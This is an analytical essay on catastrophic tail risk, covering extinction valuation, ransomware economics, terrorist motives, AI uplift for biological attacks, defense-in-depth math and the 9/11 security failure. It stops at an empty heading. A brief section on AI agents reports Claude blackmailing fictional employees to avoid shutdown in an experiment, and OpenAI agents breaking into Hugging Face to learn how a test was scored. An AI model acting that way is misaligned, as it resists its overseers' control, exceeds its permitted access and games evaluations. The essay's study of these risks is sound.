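Nordhaus adds that an enormous expected loss does not by itself favor any particular policy. The choice of policy should depend on how much each option changes the probability or size of the loss. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice between defenses against smaller ones. The published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), concludes that extreme events need careful analysis but that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

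### What extinction would cost

The philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom argue for giving extinction special weight without assuming that it is an infinite loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite.

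Survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second war would cause extinction. Parfit points out that the Earth may remain habitable for at least a billion years and that civilization is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would prevent nearly all of human history. A count of deaths alone leaves out this loss and makes the second war look only slightly worse than the first. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war kills 7.9 billion people and the second kills 80 million more.

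Bostrom estimated the loss from extinction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the future contains 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Some philosophers object that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that nobody suffers from never being born. On this view, extinction is only about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people.

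Bostrom's calculation also requires later generations to face very little risk of extinction. If the yearly risk stays at p forever, humanity can expect to last about 1/p years, which is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1%. Removing all the risk from a single year then adds about one year to the expected future, because it eliminates a probability p of losing about 1/p years. The gain approaches 10^16 lives only if the risk falls close to zero afterward.

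Very large finite numbers can also give tiny probabilities too much influence. Bostrom's higher estimate, which includes computer emulations of human minds, is 10^52 lives. Using that estimate, a 1-in-10^40 reduction in risk would be worth more than the lives of everyone on Earth today, even though no evidence could establish so small a change.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary, and they fail when there are many small risks. A thousand independent dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin in a given year, together create a yearly risk of about 0.1%, or 9.5% over a century.

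Ordinary expected-value reasoning can give great weight to unlikely, extreme outcomes. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the UN's climate panel would call extremely unlikely (a probability of 5% or less). He notes that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are just as unlikely in any one year.

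The weight given to extinction depends on whether the calculation counts future lives. Suppose ordinary attacks kill an average of 100,000 people a year, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000. (The sections on recorded deaths discuss actual estimates.) If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, extinction causes 80,000 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than ordinary attacks. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count too, the expected loss is 100 billion lives a year, a million times as many as ordinary attacks take.

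People who agree on the size of the loss could still disagree about whether any benefit can justify a risk of ruin. Suppose a new medicine adds a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. With 10^16 lives at stake, the expected loss is 10 million lives, so someone who maximizes expected value would accept the medicine if it saved more than 10 million people. Someone who follows a strict rule against risking ruin would reject it however many people it saved.

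## Attackers who want money and attackers who want destruction

How much damage an attack does depends partly on what the attacker wants. Thieves who could wreck a country's hospitals usually have no reason to, because most of the damage would make them no money, but an attacker who wants destruction would do it anyway.

### Where a profit-seeker stops

Damage is useful to an extortionist only while it persuades somebody to pay. If R(D) is the revenue from causing damage D, and K(D) is the expected cost, including the risk of arrest or seized funds, the profit is R(D) − K(D). It is largest at the point where one more dollar of damage would add as much to the cost as to the revenue. Revenue levels off because victims can't pay more than they have. The cost keeps rising because larger attacks bring in more police forces and intelligence agencies. With invented figures, a gang might face these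 choices:

| Damage caused | Revenue | Expected cost, including retaliation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| $500 million | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| $5 billion | $9 million | $20 million | −$11 million |

The gang does best by causing $500 million of damage, even if it has the tools to cause $5 billion, so its self-interest truncates the damage. Someone who values damage for its own sake would choose the bottom row, and would cause even more damage if possible. Retaliation may not deter a person who expects to die in the attack. Only a lack of ability, a working defense or a physical limit would then hold the damage down. Governments usually fall in between, since they may want to do an enemy great harm but have their own people and territory to protect.

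A few destructive attackers can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt a year, and each has a 1% chance of success. For 999 of them, a success causes $10 million of damage. The last one wants destruction and would cause $100 billion.

- Expected loss from the 999: 999 × 0.01 × $10 million = $99.9 million
- Expected loss from the one: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

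That one attacker accounts for about 91% of the expected loss. Halving its success rate would reduce the expected loss by 45%, while halving the success rate of all the others would reduce it by less than 5%. But the example assumes the destructive attacker is as competent as the rest. If its success rate were 0.1%, it would account for half of the expected loss, and at 0.01%, only about 9%.

### Why thieves leave most targets alone

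Most internet users neglect some security precautions, yet most get through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that this is because an attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit on the whole campaign. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks are therefore unprofitable overall, even when plenty of individual victims would be profitable.

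Herley states the condition more exactly in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. The average gain from an attack, counting failures, must exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding the right victims. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and one attack in 20 must pay off. The attacker then needs a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). The search becomes harder as profitable targets become rarer. In another of Herley's examples, one target in 100,000 is profitable and one attack in ten must pay off. With the selection method he assumes, the attacker can identify fewer than 1% of the profitable targets.

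Thieves also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to forward the money in a way that nobody can reverse. Each accomplice can make only one or two transfers. According to an estimate Herley cites, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

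The economics of theft don't restrain an attacker who isn't after money. Someone who wants to erase a hospital's records doesn't need accomplices at a bank or a profit from the average victim. Careless users have a low rate of harm partly because of those economics, so that rate is weak evidence that their defenses would hold against a different kind of attacker. If AI makes it cheap to research each victim, attacks that once lost money could become profitable, and these users could lose some of their protection against thieves too.

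### Restraint among ransomware gangs

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays for the key, makes it much easier to turn access into money. Croft (2021) reports in *Ransomware gangs show their growing reach after U.S. pipeline is shut down* that the average payment was $220,000 in the first three months of 2021. The pipeline, Colonial, runs 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and supplied nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It shut down for six days in May 2021 after an attack with ransomware made by a gang called DarkSide. The outage led to fuel shortages and higher prices.

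DarkSide licensed its software to other criminals, known as affiliates. Three days after the attack, it posted a statement that seemed to blame one of them: "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." The group promised to check each company its partners wanted to attack, "to avoid social consequences in the future."

Criminals under investigation have a reason to write such a statement, so what happened next is better evidence. As Krebs on Security (2021) reported that week, DarkSide announced that it had lost control of its servers, that someone had emptied the account it used to pay affiliates, and that it was closing. It also promised decryption tools for victims who had not yet paid. Another large gang, REvil, told its affiliates not to attack hospitals, schools or government bodies. A popular Russian crime forum banned discussion of ransomware businesses, and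 its administrator complained of too much publicity.

The attack on Colonial was a mistake according to the stopping-point argument, because it put a business worth many times the ransom at risk. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million, while DarkSide had earned an estimated $60 million or more since August 2020, according to The Hacker News (2021). But the security firm Intel 471, quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that the gangs were probably just avoiding attention and would return under new names. Their restraint limits attacks that are likely to provoke a strong response, and it lasts only while they fear that response.

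Some gangs have also given hospitals free decryption keys. In the same month as the Colonial attack, the Conti gang attacked Ireland's health service, which had to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Insurance Journal's *Irish Health Service Hackers Offer Decryption Key* (2021) reported that the gang provided a free key within a week but still threatened to publish patients' data unless it was paid $20 million.

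The LockBit gang apologized for a December 2022 attack on SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. It provided a free decryption key and expelled the affiliate responsible, citing a rule against attacks that could physically harm patients, according to Dark Reading's *Holiday Spirit?*. HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Issues Rare Apology For Attacking SickKids Hospital* notes that other hospitals hit by LockBit still faced ransom demands.

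### Accidental harm

To stop at the right point, a profit-seeker has to predict how much damage an attack will do. Andrei Barysevich, who ran the fraud-tracking firm Gemini Advisory, told Croft that the attackers probably did not understand what Colonial did or how much disruption the attack would cause.

Attackers who change their minds may be too late to prevent serious damage. Even with the free key, recovery in Ireland took more than four months, according to an independent review for the HSE, the country's health service. HIPAA Journal reports that the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is at least ten times the ransom demand. It would probably have cost more without the key.

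The gap was wider still in February 2024, when a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments for much of the American health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and later said the attack had cost about $3 billion that year. The victims and their customers bear nearly all of this cost, so it hardly affects a gang's calculation unless it leads to retaliation. Self-spreading malware can also go far beyond its intended targets, as NotPetya did in 2017.

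A thief's revenue is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and the profit motive does not reliably limit that damage. But ransomware usually leaves a way to recover at least some of the data, because victims would stop paying a gang that never provided working keys. An attacker who wanted to destroy the data would have no reason to keep a key.

### People who want destruction

Some groups have wanted to end civilization. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse. Its main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. After failing to win seats in parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device to cause earthquakes.

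Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its weapons fell far short of its aims. In 1993, members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a vaccine strain that was practically harmless. In March 1995, they released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, by Kallenborn and Ackerman's count, and injured thousands. The sarin was impure, and the attackers spread it ineffectively, by piercing plastic bags with the tips of umbrellas. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such groups have vastly exceeded their abilities, though they caution that failed attempts may be a poor guide to a successful one.

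They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder than a group would, and a group needs a shared belief. They find three kinds of belief that could plausibly unite such a group. Some believers expect a better world to follow the destruction of this one. Some radical environmentalists think other species would be better off without people. The third, which no known group has explicitly adopted, is the philosophical view that ending all life would be justified because it would end all suffering.

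Some of these beliefs limit how much destruction their holders want. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* also describes RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with its own members. An attack that made the planet uninhabitable would have defeated its purpose. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilization but not necessarily human life. These limits would not protect most people, but they would affect the choice of weapon and whether anyone survived to rebuild.

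Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let terrorists threaten humanity directly, because a contagious organism makes copies of itself. Natural barriers and the public health response still make extinction hard to achieve. Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons themselves, but they might trick one nuclear power into attacking another, for example by planting false evidence after an attack. That would depend on political leaders reacting exactly as the terrorists hoped.

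Sabotage might need much less skill. If an asteroid were approaching, one sympathizer inside a space agency might be able to ruin the mission to deflect it. But this kind of sabotage is possible only if another disaster is already on its way. Overall, Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or collapse in the near to medium term.

### Could AI bring motive and ability together?

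Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the people most able to cause mass death have seldom wanted to. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline. He recognizes exceptions, including Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. He fears that AI could give that ability to people who already have the motive.

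Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and one in 100,000 could make and release a dangerous pathogen. If the two traits were unrelated, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 people with the motive, but on average only 0.08 with both the motive and the ability. If the motive were a tenth as common among skilled people, that average would fall to 0.008. If AI then gave the ability to one in 100 of the 8,000, 80 people would have both, even though the number with the motive had not changed.

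The organizational objection is that a large attack needs several specialists, who are hard to recruit when the aim is so extreme. If Kallenborn and Ackerman are right that such beliefs rarely unite groups, this is a strong barrier today. It would weaken if AI could do the missing specialists' work, and Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that AI may lower the barriers considerably.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through years of work and can't easily learn from instructions. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider a technology much less dangerous if using it requires a lot of this skill. Amodei replies that an AI system could guide a person through the process over weeks or months and help when something went wrong, much as technical support does with a computer.

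Amodei's evidence is limited. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But tripling a one-in-10,000 chance, for example, gives only three in 10,000, and success in some areas does not show that a novice could complete the whole process. Amodei went further in his essay, writing that AI models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where someone with a technical degree outside biology could complete it.

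An attacker also needs materials, which AI advice alone can't provide. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei notes that US federal law does not require them to screen orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports mandatory screening, but not as a replacement for safeguards on AI.

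Amodei thinks the best objection, which critics rarely raise, is that people who could carry out a biological attack may choose not to. The work takes patience, the attacker might catch the disease, and a pathogen is hard to aim at a chosen victim. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible. But he considers this reluctance flimsy protection, because motives can change and some terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, prepare for a long time. In the invented example, if 99 of every 100 capable people never tried, the 80 would fall to 0.8, which is still 100 times the original 0.008.

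### AI agents with neither motive

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could cause great damage without seeking either money or destruction. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention an AI far more capable than people whose only goal is to calculate the last digit of pi. It might take resources that people need, or treat people as a threat to its work. Pi has no last digit, so the AI would never finish and would keep needing resources. An agent with a limited task might stop when it finished, but it would have no reason to avoid harm along the way unless its training or instructions gave it one.

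Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic's AI model Claude, when told it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. Critics say such experiments push the models into bad behavior. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterward. A case with real victims followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

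Deterrence may work poorly on such agents. DarkSide had servers and money to lose, but the threat of punishment would influence an agent only if it affected the agent's goal. The agent might also respond to the threat by hiding its actions. Amodei warns that many agents could fail together, because AI systems share training methods and perhaps a small number of underlying models.

Shared flaws, like wars that coincide, could make the worst year much worse without changing the average. If 1,000 independent agents each had a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, about ten would cause harm that year. If they were copies that shared a flaw with a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average would still be ten, but all 1,000 would cause harm in a year when the flaw appeared.

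## How layered defenses fail when attempts multiply

AI could multiply the number of attacks as well as the number of people able to carry them out. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a shortage of skilled people limits cyberattacks today more than a shortage of vulnerable targets does, and AI could remove that limit. Defenders usually prepare for repeated attacks with defense in depth, a series of imperfect layers of protection that an attacker must get through. A company might combine passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and software that looks for unusual activity.

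Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers of defense are needed as the number of attempts grows. Making many attempts against a single target achieves little today because self-spreading programs and networks of hijacked computers repeat the same technique, so a defense that stops one copy will usually stop them all. Lohn is concerned about AI agents inventive enough to make every attempt different.

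### Adding layers

In Lohn's blockade model, each of n layers fails with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt gets through only if every layer fails, which has probability p^n. The chance that all of N independent attempts fail is (1 − p^n)^N, so the chance of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In Lohn's example, five attempts each face ten layers of defense, and each layer fails 43% of the time. The chance that a given attempt gets through all ten layers is 0.43^10, or about 0.0002, so the chance of at least one breach in five attempts is about 0.001.

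When the risk L is small, it is roughly N × p^n, so doubling the number of attempts N doubles the risk, while each extra layer multiplies it by p = 0.43. One more layer therefore offsets about a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, and three more offset at least a tenfold increase.

| Attempts | Layers that keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% or less |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 19 |
| 5 million | 27 |
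| 5 billion | 35 |

More reliable layers have a similar effect. Ten layers could withstand 5 million attempts if each failed about 11% of the time instead of 43%. But layers cost money and can slow down or annoy the people who work behind them. Some systems, such as a website open to the public, may have only a few.

### Slowing attackers down

Layers can also delay an intruder until somebody notices. In Lohn's delay model, every layer eventually gives way. An attacker needs time τ to get past each one, and defenders detect intruders at a rate λ. The chance of passing one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), and the chance of passing all n is e^(−λτn), which replaces p^n in the formula:

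L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

If breaking a layer takes as long as defenders need on average to notice an intruder, λτ equals 1, and an attacker passes each layer unnoticed 37% of the time. With 21 layers, the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is below 0.1%. Keeping it there against a trillion attempts takes 35 layers.

If AI makes both sides a thousand times faster, λτ stays the same, but each attacker can make a thousand times as many attempts in a year. Seven more layers would offset the extra attempts. A change in relative speed is much harder to offset. If λτ falls from 1 to 0.5, the 21 layers let through about 28 of every million attempts, and the defenders need 42 layers to restore the original success rate per attempt.

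Lohn does not predict which side AI will speed up more. Some steps of an attack, such as encrypting a hard drive, take the same time whether a person or an AI gives the command. Defenders can also slow risky actions, for example by requiring human approval. However, in his longer paper on AI and cyber conflict, Lohn warns that a higher rate of attacks could cause more breaches even if the change in speed favored defenders in each attack.

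### Attackers who learn

Lohn also models attackers who learn from their failures. A layer that an attacker has broken stays open to that attacker until the defenders detect the intrusion and repair everything. An attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before breaking all n layers. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, Lohn puts the chance of breaking every layer unnoticed at u^(n(1−p)/p).

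Lohn considers a case with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, in which each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The average attacker would fail 285 times before breaking all 15 layers, and the chance that none of those failures is detected is 0.95^285, or less than one in 2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is then just under 5%. Lohn adds that doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the attempts needed to break a layer would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

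But this calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures, and some attackers will be luckier. Because an attempt is as likely to break a layer as to expose the attacker, the chance of getting past each layer unnoticed is roughly 50%. The chance of getting past all 15 is then about 1 in 32,768, so about three of the 100,000 attackers should succeed. If the number of failures varies randomly, the probability of at least one breach is between 87% and 99%, depending on whether the attempt that breaks a layer can also expose the attacker. A modest number of extra layers can still offset a huge number of attackers, but it takes 22 layers rather than 15 to bring that probability back below 5%.

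The model also assumes that attackers don't share their discoveries, since defenders might be listening. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a version in which the layers broken by different attackers add up. The number of layers must then exceed the number of attackers times the ratio of the time needed to find and fix a broken layer to the time needed to break one. If finding and fixing a layer takes as long as breaking it, defending against 100,000 attackers requires more than 100,000 layers. Lohn considers this untenable against many attackers unless defenders can slow them down greatly and make repairs quickly.

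### Layers that fail together

The number of layers matters so much in the blockade model because the layers fail independently. Lohn's 2019 paper relaxes this assumption with a dependence factor f, which is above 1 when layers tend to fail together. One attempt then gets through with probability f^(n−1) × p^n. In the ten-layer example, an f of 1.5 makes each attempt 38 times as likely to succeed and raises the chance of a breach in five attempts from about 0.1% to 4%.

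Tests of real security products have found this kind of dependence. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) analyzes NSS Labs' tests of 37 products against as many as 1,711 known methods of exploiting software flaws. Firewalls and intrusion-prevention devices missed an average of 5.8% of the exploits. If they had failed independently, a pair of devices would have missed about 0.34%, but pairs missed 0.8%, a dependence factor of about 2.4. The second device still caught most of the exploits that the first missed. Frei attributes the shared failures to vendors' reliance on the same sources of information about threats.

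People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to the paper, when one AI model writes software and similar models defend and test it, they are likely to overlook the same flaws. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

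### A common cause sets a floor

In the model with a dependence factor, each new layer still reduces the risk as long as f × p is below 1. A common-cause failure is worse because one flaw opens every layer, however many there are. A stolen administrator's password might do this. The following calculation extends the blockade model and is not Lohn's own.

Suppose each attempt has a probability b of defeating all the layers through a common cause, and otherwise faces n independent layers as before. The chance that one attempt gets through is

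q = b + (1 − b) × p^n

and the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding layers reduces p^n toward zero, but q can never fall below b. If b is one in a million and there are a million attempts, the chance of at least one breach is at least 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

| Layers (each fails 43% of the time) | Chance of a breach in a million attempts, no common cause | Chance with a one-in-a-million common cause |
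|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 65% |
| 30 | 0.001% | 63% |
| 40 | less than 0.000001% | 63% |

With 17 or more layers, the common cause accounts for most of the risk. To lower the chance of a breach to 0.1%, defenders would have to reduce the number of attempts to a thousand or make the common cause a thousand times rarer.

The 63% figure assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through all the layers. Suppose instead that the defenses have a one-in-a-million chance of starting out with a flaw that lets every attacker through. The chance of any breach through that flaw is then only one in a million, but if the flaw exists, all million attempts succeed.

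Correlation between steps makes failures rarer but more widespread, as it does among AI agents that share a flaw. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a paper on AI security systems, gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, and the chance that both fail is 0.25%. With the correlation measured in the paper, the chance of at least one failure falls to 8.3%, while the chance that both fail rises to 1.7%. Correlation therefore lowers the risk if either failure alone would cause harm, but raises it if each step backs up the other.

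### When the largest attacks get through more often

A high breach probability doesn't by itself separate the typical case from the tail case. Let A(x) be the number of attempts a year that would cause at least x in damage if they succeeded. If every attempt has the same chance q of success, the expected number of events a year causing at least x is q × A(x). Halving q halves this exceedance curve at every x, but doesn't change its tail exponent or the share of damage that comes from the largest 1% of breaches. If q falls to a tenth while attempts of every size become ten times as common, the curve doesn't change, even though defenses stop a larger share of attacks.

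The typical-case and worst-case balances diverge when the most capable attackers, who could do the most damage, also get through more often. Lohn (2019) notes that militaries and critical infrastructure may face a few highly skilled attackers, while companies with valuable data face many less skilled ones. Suppose both kinds attack the same system, and each layer of defense fails 43% of the time against a less skilled attacker and 80% against a highly skilled one.

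| Layers | Success rate of ordinary attempts | Success rate of elite attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 1.2% |

Going from 5 to 20 layers makes an ordinary attempt about 300,000 times less likely to succeed but an elite attempt only 28 times less likely, so the tail-case balance improves far less. If AI also made elite attempts 100 times as common, there would be about 3.5 times as many elite breaches as with 5 layers, even though defenders would be stopping nearly every ordinary attack.

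*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) found a gap of this kind when it tested 1,599 malware samples against the detection engines of 32 antivirus products. With only the ten best engines, the average miss rate was practically zero for at least three-quarters of the samples. But the hardest samples still escaped at least half of the checks, about as often as when the weaker engines were included. The samples came from 2008, and the study tested only one component of each product. It also measured how hard the samples were to detect, and the hardest to detect may not be the most damaging.

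The typical-case and worst-case balances can also diverge if each breach does more damage. Lohn's 2019 paper defines risk as the likelihood of a breach multiplied by its impact, and holds the impact constant. If defenders make breaches ten times rarer but each one becomes ten times as damaging, perhaps because more services depend on the same computers, the expected damage is unchanged. But if losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, each breach becomes about 32 times (10^1.5) as likely to cause a loss above any given high threshold. Even with a tenth as many breaches, such losses are about three times as common as before.

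### More investment on both sides

Lohn's formula also applies when attackers and defenders expand together. Suppose each layer fails 80% of the time and the number of attempts always equals the number of layers. The chance of a breach is 80% with one of each and 88% with three, but it falls to 68% with ten and 21% with twenty. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern, in which growth on both sides favors offense at first and defense later.

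*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* gives four conditions that together produce the pattern. The defender must be able to prevent nearly all harm at any point it covers fully, and must be able to cover every point if it invests enough. When it invests less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any one point, and otherwise fail.

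Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could cover every path to the target. In the model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. With two interceptors per missile, a P of 80% and a Q of 1, the defense stops an average of 96% of the missiles regardless of the attack's size, so the expected number of hits rises from 4 in an attack of 100 missiles to 40 in an attack of 1,000.

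Even where the conditions hold, defenders still have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. When attackers use AI against businesses without these protections, the phase that favors offense may continue.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure an attack by its expected success, which leaves out how widely losses vary. A guaranteed loss of ten computers scores the same as a 1% chance of losing a thousand. Their software model also counts flaws without regard to the damage each one allows. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 99% of them. On average, the attackers have about ten flaws that the defenders missed, compared with 250 when each side finds half. This is a large improvement by the model's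 measure, but the attackers need only one of the ten if it opens every layer of a power grid's defenses.

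## Catastrophes that got through usually successful defenses

Researchers can't estimate how often real defenses fail without knowing how many attacks those defenses faced. That number is uncertain even for terrorism, which police and scholars follow closely. In *The Plots that Failed*, the political scientist Erik Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years and found that ordinary police work stopped most of them.

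### Counting plots that came to nothing

Dahl later worked on a database that also includes successful plots. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Only 15 succeeded completely and another ten in part. Police, informants or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots.

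The success rate depends on when a plan starts to count as a plot. Of the 114 plots with enough information, 42 reached the final stage, in which the attackers set out to act. The authorities had known about 12 of those 42 since the plotters first discussed them. In most of the 12, undercover officers supplied harmless weapons and waited for the plotters to use them.

| Plots included | Number | Share that succeeded completely |
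|---|---|---|
| All plots | 121 | 12% |
| Plots that reached the final stage | 42 | 36% |
| Plots that reached the final stage before anyone discovered them | 30 | 50% |

The last two rows assume that all 15 successes were among the 30 plots that nobody discovered earlier. It is hard to say which row best describes the defense, because a police sting may stop someone who would soon have found a real bomb, or someone who would have done nothing without the officer's help. Dahl notes that organizations studying terrorism trials consider the government's claims of foiled plots exaggerated.

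Other lists use different rules. *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts 53 of its 60 plots as thwarted. *Terrorism Since 9/11* (Mueller 2020) collects Islamist cases that "have come to light" and in which the United States was, or appeared to be, a target. No public list can include plots that intelligence agencies keep secret or plans that people abandoned because the defenses looked too strong.

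Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. The share that were foiled or failed rose to 51%, from 41% in 2024. But that share combines very different kinds of attack. Police foiled 15 of 24 jihadist attacks, while left-wing and anarchist attackers completed 11 of 12, mostly against buildings and vehicles, and hurt nobody. If anarchists set fewer fires, the overall share would rise even if policing stayed the same. Each country also classifies cases under its own laws, and Europol warns against judging the threat from such counts alone.

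These counts weight every plot equally, but the September 11 attacks, which fall within START's period, killed many more people than the other 120 plots combined.

### Hijackers who did not want to negotiate

According to the staff findings in the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004), American aviation security had seven layers in 2001: intelligence, passenger prescreening, airport access control, checkpoints, baggage checks, cargo checks, and onboard security. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. Many people in aviation security took the quiet decade before the attacks as confirmation that the system worked, and one security official testified that his agency thought it had won the battle against hijacking.

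Ten years without a hijacking is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because there would be a 5% chance of that even if the yearly chance of a hijacking were 26%. Most earlier hijackers also wanted something in return for their hostages, so the record showed little about how well the defense would work against hijackers who wanted to die.

Airline crews learned to meet hijackers' demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police. *Adaptation*, a section of the commission's final report, attributes this approach to scores of earlier hijackings, in which longer standoffs were more likely to end peacefully. The approach depended on hijackers having negotiable demands.

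Other layers of defense depended on similar beliefs. Prescreening flagged nine of the 19 hijackers, but this affected only their checked bags. Airlines searched those bags for explosives or held them until the passenger had boarded, on the theory that a bomber would not want to die with his bomb. Checkpoint staff allowed knives with blades under four inches, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not consider menacing. None of the country's 33 air marshals protected domestic flights.

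The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that the hijackers had to beat only one layer of defense, the checkpoint. All 19 got through, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. This was a common-cause failure because the defenses shared a mistaken belief about the enemy. A stronger cockpit door would have made little difference while crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers. A pilots' representative said in early 2001 that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

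The FAA had considered the possibility of suicide hijackings since at least 1998. In a text quoted in Government Executive's *Panel highlights FAA failures before terrorist attacks* (2004), it reasoned that hijackers planning a "spectacular explosion" would probably prefer a domestic flight. But the agency told airlines in 2000 and early 2001 that it had no sign that any group was considering such an attack. Cathal Flynn, its former security chief, denied at a hearing that the agency had been complacent, citing serious threats against flights in the Pacific and extra measures at airports overseas.

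After the attacks, a new federal agency took over passenger screening and airlines reinforced their cockpit doors. Passengers had abandoned the belief that they should cooperate with hijackers before the attacks were even over. People aboard the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed before it reached Washington. The stronger doors also created a new danger, that one pilot could lock out the other. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot did this to his captain and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

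### The Gaza barrier

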